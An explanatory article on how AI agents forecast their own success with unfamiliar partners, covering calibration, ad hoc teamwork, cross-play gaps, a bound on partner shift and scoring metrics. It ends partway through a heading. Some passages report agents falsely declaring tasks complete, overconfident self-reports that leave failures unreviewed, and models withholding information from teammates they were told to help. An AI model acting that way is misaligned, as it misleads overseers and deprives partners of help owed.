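# How well AI agents judge their own performance with unfamiliar partners

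## What it means for an agent to misjudge itself with a new partner

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. Much of this work involves a partner, which is any person or other agent whose behaviour affects whether the task succeeds, such as a customer, a colleague or a robot from another manufacturer. Self-assessment is the agent's estimate of the probability that it will succeed. The estimate is based on experience with the partners it encountered in training or testing, so it can be badly wrong when a new partner behaves differently.

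Developers often test customer service agents on τ-bench, a set of tasks in which the agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop. The agent looks up and changes records in a database, follows the company's rules, and talks with a customer who wants, for example, to return part of an order. An attempt succeeds if the database ends in the right state and the agent has given the customer the information the task requires. A second language model normally plays the customer, because real people cost more and take longer.

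Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers with real people and kept the agent and the scoring the same. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, did much the same for the shop tasks, with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Real people behave differently from the simulated customers, who are polite and much alike, supply every detail at the outset, and seldom push back when the agent gets something wrong.

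Suppose, as an addition to these studies, that the agent states before each conversation how likely it is to succeed. It knows its tools and the company's rules, which are the same as in the test, but it has no hint that this customer will leave out the order number and lose patience over the follow-up question. Its forecast therefore stays the same while its success rate changes. Although the agent hasn't changed, it judged itself correctly in the test and now misjudges itself.

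### Doing well, predicting it, and noticing the stranger

When an agent works with a new partner, we can ask three questions: how well it performs, whether it can predict that performance, and whether it notices that the partner is new. People often treat evidence about one of these as an answer to another.

Take an agent that serves 100 real customers after a test with simulated ones. It resolves 30 requests, and it had given each a chance of about 30%. The service is poor, but whoever reads the forecasts knows to send these customers elsewhere. A rival agent resolves 85 requests and had given each a chance of 50%. It is much the better agent and much the worse forecaster, and a supervisor who trusts its numbers will take it off work that it does well. ("Knowing" asks nothing of an agent's inner life here. An agent knows how it will do if its forecasts agree with its results.)

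Noticing that a partner is unfamiliar is separate from forecasting performance with that partner accurately. An agent may recognize from the first message that a customer is unlike any it met in the test, but still repeat its old forecast because it cannot tell how the difference will affect its chances of success. Another agent may notice nothing and still forecast correctly by luck, because the new customers happen to be about as easy as the old ones. A test that contains only such customers cannot distinguish this luck from skill.

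A higher success rate with unfamiliar partners shows that an agent performs better with them, but not whether it judges its own performance accurately. Assessing both requires two counts, which *StressWeb* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate websites, keeps separately: the tasks an agent completed and the tasks it claimed to have completed. *StressWeb* disrupts the web pages rather than a partner, but the same counts would work in tests with new partners.

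A new partner is not necessarily a bad one, and a bad partner can be easy to predict. *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026) describes a simulated agent that keeps a separate level of confidence for each partner, based on how well it predicts that partner's responses. A partner who always cheats is as predictable as one who always cooperates, so a lack of surprises is not evidence that things will go well. A favourable partner can also be inconsistent, and therefore hard to model. One weakness of the design bears directly on the customer-service case. If a reliable partner suddenly turns, the agent keeps acting on the confidence it built up earlier, because it has no way to infer that this confidence is out of date.

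### What makes a forecast good

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If an agent is well calibrated, about 70% of the attempts to which it gives a 70% chance succeed. Discrimination is the ability to rank successes above failures, regardless of how high the forecasts are on average. An agent can be good at either without being good at the other. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, describe their measure of discrimination as "indifferent to calibration".

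An agent that predicts an 80% chance of success before every conversation, and succeeds in 80% of them, is perfectly calibrated. But its identical forecasts can't help a supervisor who has time to check only ten conversations choose which ten. Another agent might predict 95% before each success and 90% before each failure. Its forecasts rank its attempts perfectly, but if half of them fail, its average forecast is 92.5%, far above its 50% success rate.

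A change of partner can damage either the ranking of an agent's forecasts or their overall level. If real customers make every request harder by about the same amount, the ranking stays correct but the forecasts are too high, and lowering them all will fix the problem. If real customers make some easy requests hard and leave the rest alone, the ranking becomes wrong too. Simply lowering every forecast can't correct the ranking, because it leaves the attempts in the same order.

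The word "calibration" has a second use in this field that can mislead readers. Zhou and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues both report a calibration error that compares the agent's success rate with simulated users to its success rate with real ones, at each level of task difficulty. The agent states no probability. In effect, the developer treats the success rate with simulated users as a forecast of the success rate with real ones. Seshadri and colleagues rightly note that an improvement in success rate need not improve this kind of calibration, or the other way round.

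### Conventions, and partners who do not share them

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, guided by a reward. The agent acts according to a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next action given everything the agent has observed and done so far. A value function estimates the total reward the agent can expect from a given point onward if it keeps to its policy. When the only reward is 1 for success or 0 for failure at the end, and later rewards count in full, the value function estimates the agent's probability of success.

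That expectation depends on the agent's partners. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) considers settings such as cars from different companies sharing a road, or a warehouse where two companies supply the robots and lifting a box takes three of them. Its method gives the value function a summary of how the teammates have behaved as an extra input, so that the estimate can differ from team to team. A value function without such an input can still reflect the partners indirectly, through the history it receives, but only to the extent that it learned to do so in training.

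*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small game. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten identical levers, and they earn a point if they pull the same one. An agent that trains with a copy of itself will settle on some lever, say the fourth, and the pair will score 1 every time. Pulling the fourth lever is a convention, meaning one of several ways to coordinate that succeeds only if both players follow it. Testing the agent with a copy of itself, or with a partner from the same training run, is called self-play. In cross-play, the agent is paired with one from a separate training run, which may have settled on a different lever. They match one time in ten on average, so their expected score is 0.1. The agent plays just as it did in training, and its value function still predicts a score of 1.

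The same thing that happens with levers can happen on a road. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes hypothetical robots that learn by self-play to swerve either left or right, with the direction varying at random between training runs. When robots from different runs meet, they crash half the time.

Hu and colleagues use the term "zero-shot coordination" for cooperating with an unseen partner at the first attempt. In a version of the lever game, one lever pays 0.9 and the other nine still pay 1. Agents trained together through self-play avoid the 0.9 lever because they can settle on one that pays 1. But the 0.9 lever is the only one a stranger can single out, since the other nine are identical. Two agents that both choose it earn 0.9, while two that guess among the other nine expect about 0.11. Other-play, the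 method in the paper's title, finds this answer by training the agent with a partner for whom the identical levers are in a random order, so the agent can't rely on a lever's position.

Ad hoc teamwork is the broader problem of cooperating with teammates met for the first time, with no prior agreement. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the agent has had no chance to coordinate in advance, that it cannot redesign its teammates' behavior, and that everyone shares a common objective, though some may have further aims of their own. The survey treats zero-shot coordination as the special case in which all parties receive identical rewards. Hu and colleagues add that ad hoc teamwork, unlike zero-shot coordination, usually leaves time to learn about the teammates during the task and does not assume that they were designed for meeting strangers.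 The case of the customer with the missing order number fits ad hoc teamwork better on both counts, because the agent has a few messages in which to learn about the customer, and nobody trained the customer to be easy for agents to work with.

The usual measure in this literature is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that a large gap shows that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions from their training. This gap measures performance, and an agent's forecasts of its own scores may be right or wrong whatever the size of the gap.

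Unlike the lever-pullers, agents that can talk can check whether they understand each other, but this helps only if they do it. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) give two language-model agents maps of the same maze, each with about half the squares hidden, and let them agree on a route in whatever words they like. In one exchange, an agent gives positions as row and column, and the other reads them as column and row. The start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same under either reading, so the opening messages seem to confirm that the two understand each other.

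### Where the question comes from

Three lines of research meet here, and each of them began with a piece missing.

*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) established ad hoc teamwork as a formal challenge. It opens with the example of a cyclist who falls in a park abroad. Several strangers run to help, and none of them knows who has a phone, who has first-aid training or who speaks which language. Someone who knows first aid should examine the cyclist, unless one of the others is a doctor. A good ad hoc teammate therefore has to assess its own capabilities as well as the others'. In the paper's proposed test, an evaluator replaces a random member of a competent team with one candidate and records the team's score, then does the same with a rival candidate and picks the one with the higher total. Neither candidate has to state how well it expects to do, so the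 test does not measure self-assessment.

In robotics, *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues) defines proficiency self-assessment as a robot's ability to forecast or measure how good it is at a particular task under particular conditions. The definition extends to teams that the robot may join. A robot can assess itself before a task to predict its performance, during the task to adapt or change its goal, and afterwards to inform later behaviour and learning. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) breaks a machine's confidence in itself into factors that the machine can compute separately, including the expected outcome, the quality of its model of the world and its past experience. The paper does not cover systems of several agents, though Israelsen and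 colleagues think some of the ideas may transfer.

Research on self-assessment in language models started with question answering. Kadavath and colleagues asked a model for the probability that an answer it had proposed was true. They also trained models to estimate, before proposing any answer, the probability "that I know", but noted that a model might learn how hard a question is in general rather than whether it can answer the question itself. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) moved from "I know" to "I succeed", the probability that an agent will complete a task of many steps, given the information available at the time. They ask for this estimate before, during and after the work, much as the roboticists do. The work is repairing software, and the information may include the task description, the state of the code, the steps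 so far or the finished repair. It does not include anything about a partner, because the task does not involve one.

### What depends on the forecast

An agent's first decision with a new client is whether to accept the work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, point out that an agent must know when not to act if failure has serious consequences. They offer language models contracts that pay a dollar for a solved task and cost a dollar for a failed one. An agent working for a client on those terms with a 70% chance of success would gain 40 cents per contract on average, so it should accept. If an unfamiliar client cuts the true chance to 40%, the agent would lose 20 cents per contract on average, but it would keep accepting because its decision rule, though sound, still relies on the 70% estimate.

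Human review also depends on the agent's forecast of its own performance. Kaddour and colleagues describe people reviewing only the work that an agent doubts and accepting the rest, which they call dangerous when the agent's estimates are poorly calibrated. The failures that matter most then go unreviewed. *StressWeb* also notes that many web agents end a task by declaring it complete. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished therefore stops working as well as misreporting the result.

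An agent hands a customer over to a person or a more capable system only if its forecast of its own success is low enough. *Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and large language models, lists escalation to a stronger model as one use of an agent's estimate, along with deciding how many turns and how much reasoning to use. An agent that forecasts too high keeps customers it cannot help, while one that forecasts too low hands over customers it would have served well. If the agent hands over too many such customers, the company may reasonably stop using it.

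A supervisor may struggle to catch these errors by watching the agent at work. People routinely see somebody do one thing and infer what else that person can do, but Israelsen and colleagues argue that this skill does not carry over to machines, which succeed and fail in ways that people do not. Watching an agent handle a hundred simulated customers smoothly is therefore a poor guide to how it will do with a real one.

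## Why a change of partner makes the forecast wrong

The reward an agent can expect depends on its partner's policy as well as its own. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that cook with a partner in a video game, makes this explicit by labelling each value with two policies, the agent's own and everyone else's. A new partner changes the second policy, and usually the true value too. The agent's estimate stays the same because it is stored in the weights of a neural network, which haven't been retrained.

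In their work on robot teams from different companies, Wang and colleagues train the value function, which produces the agent's estimate, to minimize the squared difference between its output and the return that followed. The number with the smallest average squared error is the mean, so the network learns the average result over the partners it met in training. Suppose that half of those partners give the agent a 100% chance of success and the other half 80%. Unless the agent can tell them apart at the start, its opening forecast will be 90% for every partner, which is correct only on average. If only the harder half turns up after deployment, the forecast will be ten percentage points too high, even though the agent has met partners like these before.

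### How much a small difference can cost

We can put an upper limit on how much a new partner lowers the success rate. Suppose a task has H steps and the partner takes one action at each step. In a given situation, after the same history, the total variation distance between the old and new partners is half the sum, over all possible actions, of the absolute difference in their probabilities of taking that action. It is 0 if they behave identically and 1 if they have no action in common. For example, if the old partner always answers the question just asked, and the new one does so 98% of the time and otherwise changes the subject, the distance is half of 0.02 + 0.02, or 0.02. Let ε be the largest distance in any situation that can arise.

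Now imagine running the task twice in parallel, once with each partner, with the same luck in everything else. The agent makes the same random choices in both runs and its tools behave the same way. Two distributions at distance ε overlap by 1 − ε, so we can arrange the partners' random choices such that they take the same action with probability at least 1 − ε, while each still acts with its own correct probabilities. If they do act alike at the first step, both runs reach the same situation at the second step, and the same reasoning applies again. The runs therefore stay identical to the end with probability at least (1 − ε)^H. Identical runs have the same outcome, so only runs that split can contribute to a difference in success. The success probability can change by at most

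1 − (1 − ε)^H.

With H = 20 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 0.33. A partner who differs by two percentage points at each step can therefore change the success rate by up to about 33 points over a 20-step task. The limit is about 10 points for a five-step task and 87 points for a 100-step task, so an agent's forecast can be further off on longer tasks.

Later sections will also use the following example. Suppose a customer-service agent succeeds in 90% of its test conversations, each with 20 customer messages. The test customers always answer the question the agent has just asked, and the agent depends on this convention so completely that one answer to a different question makes the conversation fail. Each message from a real customer has a 98% chance of following the convention. The agent still forecasts a 90% success rate, but its actual rate with real customers is 0.90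 × 0.98^20, or about 60%.

The loss here is 30 points, slightly below the limit of 33, because some of the derailed conversations would have failed anyway. In the worst case, all of them would otherwise have succeeded, and the success rate falls to 57%. An agent that could recover from half of the derailed exchanges would lose less, with a success rate of 0.90 × 0.99^20, or about 74%.

The forecast in the example stays at 90% for two reasons. About two-thirds of conversations with real customers contain no deviation, so they look just like the test conversations. In the remaining third, the agent reaches situations that never came up with the test customers, so its value function has no training data for them. The function's output might fall after a deviation, but the function wasn't trained to lower it.

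The limit works in both directions, since a new partner can also be easier. The actual change in the success rate can be smaller than the limit. For example, a customer who writes in capital letters may have a distance of 1 from the test customers at every message and not affect the result. A developer also cannot calculate ε without data on the new partner's behaviour, and for real people ε would often be so large that the limit comes close to 1 and rules nothing out. I would not use the limit to predict a success rate, but it is useful for showing that a partner can seem nearly the same at every step and still make the forecast badly wrong.

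### Scores with partners from other training runs

Cross-play experiments show how much an agent's score can change with a new partner. Researchers rarely record the agent's forecast in these experiments, but its self-play score is roughly what its value function has learned to predict. The gap between its self-play and cross-play scores therefore indicates the likely error in its forecast.

Biswas and colleagues use a version of the game Overcooked in which two cooks stand on opposite sides of a divider and can each reach only half of the ingredients. They have 40 steps to make any one of three salads, each of which needs an ingredient from each side, and they cannot exchange messages. Agents succeeded every time with the partners they had trained with, but only 18.75% of the time with partners they had not met. Choosing different salads explains only part of this drop, because agents from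 separate training runs that had settled on the same salad also failed often. They had also learned habits that their new partners did not share, such as using movements as signals.

Hanabi, a cooperative card game, depends even more on convention. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and they have a small supply of hints, so pairs that train together learn to give each hint extra meaning. In *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023), an agent trained by self-play averaged 23.7 points out of 25 with a copy of itself, but 11.3 and 8.0 with two versions of an agent trained to avoid arbitrary conventions. These averages come from only three games each, but the drop is far larger than the spread between games.

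Wang and colleagues (2024) trained teams with five learning methods and then mixed the teams. Their results show how much the gap depends on the task. The table gives the scores for one method, VDN, on a task in which three agents chase a prey and on four battles from the video game StarCraft II.

| Task | VDN team on its own | VDN mixed with other methods' teams |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents chase a prey | 14.3 | 4.3 |
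| Five marines against six | 17.2 | 10.6 |
| Eight marines against nine | 19.8 | 16.5 |
| Ten marines against eleven | 19.9 | 18.1 |
| Three stalkers against five zealots | 9.9 | 11.0 |

Mixing teams lowers the score most in the chase, probably because the team earns its main reward only when at least two agents reach the prey at the same time. In the battle of ten against eleven, the mixed teams lose only 9% of the score. Part of the reason may be that Wang and colleagues average over every possible split, so a team of ten may include nine agents that trained together.

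In the last battle, the mixed teams scored slightly higher, but the difference is within the margin of error. The gain was clear when VDN agents joined agents trained specifically for ad hoc teamwork. The score rose to 19.4, almost double what the VDN team scored alone, so a forecast based on self-play would have been much too low.

The gap in these tasks is also larger than is typical. Wang and colleagues wanted teams with distinct conventions, so they dropped several tasks in which mixing made little difference. A developer with a new task can't know how large the gap will be without running the test.

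An agent that scores well with copies of itself may not score well with unfamiliar partners. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) adapted a simulated driver from Boston to Singapore by letting it practise on a map of Singapore among copies of itself. Its success rate rose from 42% to over 90%, but in the main evaluation the same policy controlled every moving vehicle. The paper reports tests with other drivers separately. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. Failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36.0% of attempts to 0.9%, while failures that involved a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. The result is good evidence that the driver can handle a new city, but it doesn't predict how the driver will do among cars that behave differently.

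### When the partner adapts too

Real partners change their behaviour in response to the agent, which makes forecasting harder than it is with partners who have fixed habits. Two partners may act alike for ten steps and then react in completely different ways to the agent's first mistake, because one is patient and the other isn't.

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved that no learning method can guarantee that an agent will succeed by learning about its partner as they play. They studied a simple game that two players, Alice and Bob, repeat forever. Alice knows the payoffs but not Bob's strategy. Her regret is the long-run average payoff she would have got by playing the best fixed action from the start, minus the average she actually gets.

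Some partners make regret unavoidable. For example, Bob may cooperate until Alice makes one wrong move and then refuse forever, and she cannot know in advance which move is wrong. Loftin and Oliehoek exclude such partners by requiring Bob to be "open-ended", which means that if Alice commits to an action for good, her average payoff will approach a value that depends only on that action, whatever has happened before. Bob always forgives, but he may take a long time. A familiar strategy that meets this requirement is to respond to Alice's most frequent action. If she has played one action a thousand times, she may have to play another more than a thousand times before Bob responds to it.

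The proof uses a repeated version of the lever game from the previous section, with N actions. For any learning method Alice uses, one can construct a forgiving Bob who defeats it.

Suppose first that Alice eventually settles on one action. Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. At least one of the N actions must have had at most a 1 in N chance of being her choice. From then on, Bob plays that action whenever she has just played it, and otherwise keeps playing at random. If she has settled on a different action, she never tries the one Bob would match, so she scores 1/N on average when she could have scored 1.

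If Alice instead never stops switching actions, Bob uses his knowledge of her method to predict how long she will stay with her current one. He plays at random for that long and would start matching her just afterwards. She almost always switches too early to discover that any action would have scored close to 1 on average if she had stuck with it.

If Alice's method sometimes settles and sometimes keeps switching, Bob can use whichever of the two strategies causes her more regret. Her regret is at least ½ × ((N − 2)/N)², where N is the number of actions, less an amount that Bob can make as small as he likes. With ten actions that is 0.32 per round, in a game where the most she can score is 1.

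The theorem relies on a Bob who, unlike any customer, knows Alice's learning method completely and doesn't have to care about his own payoff. If her method mixes settling and switching, a computer may not be able to carry out Bob's strategy, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable method could succeed against every computable, forgiving partner. But the reason Alice fails still applies to ordinary partners. Her record shows how Bob responded to what she did, for as long as she did it. To forecast how a new way of working with him would go, she would need to know how he would respond if she did something else for longer, and her record doesn't show that.

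Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners reason to a limited depth. A level-0 partner has fixed habits, a level-1 partner adapts to fixed habits, and a level-2 partner expects others to adapt. This assumption excludes a partner designed to frustrate the agent but allows partners who learn.

### Training with partners that adapt

NestRL, the training method of Biswas and colleagues, applies that suggestion in the kitchen. The researchers write three level-0 cooks by hand, each of which makes one salad and ignores its partner. They then train level-1 cooks with all three, so the level-1 cooks learn to work out which salad their partner is making and help make it. Finally, they train the level-2 agent with ten level-1 cooks that have stopped learning. This matters because agents that learn at the same time can develop private signals, as the agents with the 18.75% success rate did.

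Biswas and colleagues prove that their method prevents such signals, but only under certain assumptions. The most demanding is that a single policy is a best response to every partner in the training group. Their experiment is therefore more informative than the proof. It compares six network designs, each trained once with the fixed level-0 cooks and once with the adaptive level-1 cooks, and tests them all with ten adaptive cooks not used in training.

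| Network design | Success after training with fixed cooks | Success after training with adaptive cooks |
|---|---|---|
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| NestRL's own | 63% | 82% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |

The agents in the middle column had succeeded about 95% of the time with fixed cooks. An agent that used this rate as its forecast would have overestimated its success with new partners by 32 to 60 percentage points. The network design that did worst after one kind of training did best after the other, which suggests that the choice of training partners matters more here than network design.

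Agents trained with fixed cooks tend to wait for their partner to choose a salad. That works with a partner who never waits, but two agents that both wait make no progress. NestRL's agent learned to lead, committing to a salad before its partner in about 80% of episodes, compared with 23% to 46% for the other designs after training with fixed cooks.

The test cooks came from the same procedure as the training cooks but with different random seeds, so they were new but similar. To test less familiar partners, Biswas and colleagues asked 25 people to play ten episodes with NestRL's agent and ten with PACE, the strongest rival design. The pairs delivered a salad in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL's agent and 52.0% with PACE. NestRL's agent also improved over the five episodes of a round, while PACE did not.

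These figures are close to the success rates with the simulated adaptive cooks, which were 82% for NestRL's agent and 56% for PACE trained with fixed cooks. For PACE, a forecast based on the adaptive cooks would have been off by four points, and one based on the fixed cooks by more than forty. The close match may be partly luck, since the test involved only 25 people and one game, but it's encouraging for anyone who wants a usable forecast before an agent meets real partners.

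### Language-model agents

A language model doesn't learn a game by playing thousands of rounds with one partner, so it might not pick up private conventions. Agashe and colleagues concluded in 2023 that language-model agents are robust to unfamiliar partners. In Hanabi, GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.7 points with a copy of itself, and 15.0 and 12.0 with the two unfamiliar agents that had greatly lowered the self-play agent's score. In Overcooked, it mostly matched or beat specially trained agents when paired with programs that imitate human players.

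This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The unfamiliar agents in Hanabi give hints that are meant literally, which makes them about the easiest unfamiliar partners one could choose. GPT-4-turbo's score with a copy was also already low, so it had less room to fall. In Overcooked, the claim of robustness is based on a comparison with other methods. GPT-4-turbo still scored lower than it had with a copy in four of the five kitchens. In one where neither cook can finish a dish alone, it fell from 180 points to 120 or 80, depending on which side it played. Agashe and colleagues ran only one trial from each side, so the exact scores are unreliable, but they don't show that the partner made no difference.

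*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses much simpler games, in which a failure is easier to explain. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch a light on or off as a free signal, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also stop the game for a reward of a point or less. If both know what the light means, they score 10. If they have never agreed on a meaning, the light is useless, and the best choice is to remove the wall and score a certain 5.

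Frontier models often used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro as Alice acknowledged that any meaning was arbitrary, then decided that "on" usually stands for the cat. GPT-5.2 as Bob decided that the natural meaning was the dog. Pairs of different models acted as if they shared a convention, although the instructions had explained that their partners were independently developed, and they scored well below 5 on average.

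We can infer something about Alice's self-assessment from her choice, even though nobody asked her for a forecast. If Bob always guesses, and reads the light correctly with probability q, the light is worth 20q − 10 points on average. That beats a certain 5 only if q is above 75%. With no shared convention, q is 50%, so a model that chooses the light to maximize its expected score overestimates q by at least 25 percentage points. The models may instead choose the light because they dislike giving up the 5 points, and Hayler and colleagues observed a strong aversion to doing so.

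An agent can also fail when its partner is an identical copy. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that it was playing with a copy of itself, it removed the wall in 5% of games, down from about 75%. It also turned on the light no matter which animal it saw, so Bob could not use the light to work out which animal was there. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of nine such games, even when each was paired with itself.

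More capable models don't reliably do better. In the original game, two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, found the safe solution that larger ones missed. More reasoning made some models remove the wall more often and others less. Changing "on" and "off" to "red" and "blue", or translating the game into German, also changed what the models did, though the payoffs stayed the same. This makes forecasting harder, because a partner running the same model may behave differently if its instructions are in another language.

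Hayler and colleagues fixed the problem in the cat-and-dog game by giving both players the same short text of general principles for coordination. The players then consistently took the safe 5 points. Such a text is a sensible standard for developers to adopt, but it's a form of prior agreement and won't help with a partner who has never seen it.

Biswas and colleagues' test of a newer model, GPT-6.1, helps reconcile these findings. The model played in their kitchens through an interface that turned its plans into movements, and it received a summary of earlier episodes with the same partner. It succeeded every time with fixed cooks and 89% of the time with adaptive cooks who could make every salad. With the adaptive cooks, it could pick a salad and rely on the partner to follow. In a larger kitchen, where each partner could make only two of six salads and the model had to find out which,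 it succeeded 33% of the time. NestRL's agent, which was trained with partners of this kind, succeeded 77% of the time. It had learned to pick up an ingredient, watch how the partner reacted, and switch if necessary.

The tests therefore differ in what the agent has to find out. In most Overcooked kitchens, the agent can see what its partner is doing, and an adaptive partner will make up for a poor choice. In the cat-and-dog game, the agent doesn't know how its partner will interpret a signal, and has no second round in which to find out. In the kitchen with limited partners, the agent can learn what it needs to know, but only by trying. GPT-6.1 did learn there, and its success rate rose from 16% in the first episode with a partner to 46% in the fifth. A single forecast for all the episodes with a partner would therefore be wrong for both the first and the last.

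Even a partner that understands the task and could help may not do so. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) studied language-model agents that were told to help each other and lost nothing by sharing information. They automated one side of the communication to distinguish agents that couldn't cooperate from those that could but didn't. Several capable models withheld information from their teammates even though they gained nothing by it. Clear protocols roughly doubled the performance of agents that couldn't cooperate, while small rewards for sharing helped those that could but didn't. An agent that bases its forecast on how capable its new partner is would miss failures caused by a partner that could help but doesn't.

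## Defining the forecast and scoring it

Scoring a forecast requires first specifying what counts as success, whose success the agent is forecasting, when it makes the forecast, and what it knows about its partner at that point.

### What counts as success

The outcome must be a yes or no, and something other than the agent must decide it. When results vary by degree, such as delivery time, Israelsen and colleagues have an outside evaluator set the standard that the agent assesses itself against. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) uses programming tasks because unit tests and running the code show whether the agent succeeded.

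Many other tasks need a judge. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses a language model, which agreed with human experts on 90–95% of the cases checked. If a judge like that gets one verdict in ten wrong, at random, it will record the customer-service agent's 90% success rate with test customers as 82% (0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10) and its 60% success rate with real customers as 58%. A perfectly calibrated forecast of 90% for the test customers will then look eight points too high, and the drop from test to real customers will look like 24 points instead of 30.

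A faulty answer key has a similar effect. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on the airline tasks of τ-bench. They kept only 26 of the 50 tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the rest. Many agents looked better calibrated on these 26 than on the full set. On the faulty tasks, an agent could solve the problem, say so with confidence, and still be scored as overconfident.

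The forecast should also cover the whole task, because multiplying separate forecasts for each step can give the wrong probability, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows. The robot in *Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Krause and colleagues, 2020) multiplies them when it has no record of performing an action as a whole. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed if the same coin lands heads. A forecast of 50% for each step is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 25%, but the agent completes the task half the time. If the second step succeeds only on tails, the agent never completes the task. Steps that share a partner are likely to be linked, since a customer who misreads one question will probably misread others.

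### Whose success

An agent can forecast whether it will do its own part or whether the whole task will get done. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026), a robot and a simulated human, each controlled by a language model, do household chores together. Only the human can clean things, fill them or switch them on, so the task can fail even if the robot does everything right. The robot usually finishes its share first, and the human then carries on alone.

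For work with unfamiliar partners, forecasting the joint outcome is better than forecasting the agent's own part. The customer cares about the joint outcome, and the agent's part in a conversation is hard to separate out. If a customer leaves out the order number and the agent never asks for it, the failure could be attributed to either of them. Where the work divides cleanly, a forecast of the agent's own part is still useful for diagnosis. If that forecast is accurate and the joint one isn't, the agent has probably misjudged its partner. There is little research on this. *Model Proficiency in Centralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which studies teams that track a moving target, describes team-level self-assessment as underexplored. All the forecasts below concern the joint outcome.

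### When, and with what information

The right forecast changes as the agent learns more. If the customer-service agent knows that its customer is real and that a single unexpected reply will make the conversation fail, it should forecast a 60% chance of success before the first message. After ten messages that follow the convention, the forecast should be 0.90 × 0.98^10, or about 74%. After one message that breaks the convention, it should be zero. These forecasts are consistent with each other, but a score that combines them is hard to interpret. A forecast made at the fifteenth message also applies only to conversations that last that long, which may be unusually difficult. Lin and colleagues therefore require calibration at each point separately.

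The agent may know nothing about its partner, or it may have a label such as "new customer", a description, or a record of earlier dealings. If it can't tell its partners apart, it can only forecast its average success rate across them. Forecasting the average shows poor self-assessment only if the agent had enough information to do better, so a test should record what the agent knew about each partner.

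Extra information can change the success rate as well as the forecast. Szlatincsán and colleagues varied what each agent could see of its partner, whether the two shared what they knew about objects in the house, and whether each had to predict the other's next action. Requiring the prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 combinations of model and information, though the prompt that asked for it also described the partner's tools, which may account for some of the effect. Predicting a partner's next action isn't the same as forecasting success, but the result suggests that asking an agent for a forecast could also disrupt its work. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) avoids this by asking its question in a separate probe, whose answer never reaches the agent doing the task.

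### Three scores

Suppose an agent has made N forecasts. Each forecast c is a number between 0 and 1, and each outcome y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares forecasts with success rates. The developer sorts the forecasts into bins, usually ten of equal width, and finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of successes. ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of forecasts in it:

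ECE = Σ over bins of (forecasts in bin / N) × |success rate in bin − average forecast in bin|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)²

AUROC measures discrimination. Pick one success and one failure at random. AUROC is the probability that the success had the higher forecast, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(c for the success > c for the failure) + ½ × P(the two are equal)

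An AUROC of 1 means that every success ranks above every failure, and 0.5 is what guessing would give.

Small choices in the calculation can affect the results. Lin and colleagues note that the number and type of bins can change which method has the lowest ECE. People tend to round their forecasts, so a forecast of exactly 70% could be counted in either of two bins. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a study of human judgments, calculates its calibration measures both ways and averages them. The AUROC formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, so an agent that always said 70% would score 0 instead of 0.5. They also subtract ECE and the Brier score from 1 so that higher is better, which a reader comparing papers could easily miss.

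A low ECE is easy to get, even with forecasts that don't separate successes from failures. Mammen and colleagues tested four ways of estimating the confidence of a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which succeeded at 22.5% of its tasks in a Linux shell. The method based on the probabilities of the model's words had by far the lowest ECE, at 0.006. But its AUROC was 0.482, slightly worse than guessing, and its Brier score was 0.175, about the same as forecasting 22.5% for every task.

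### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

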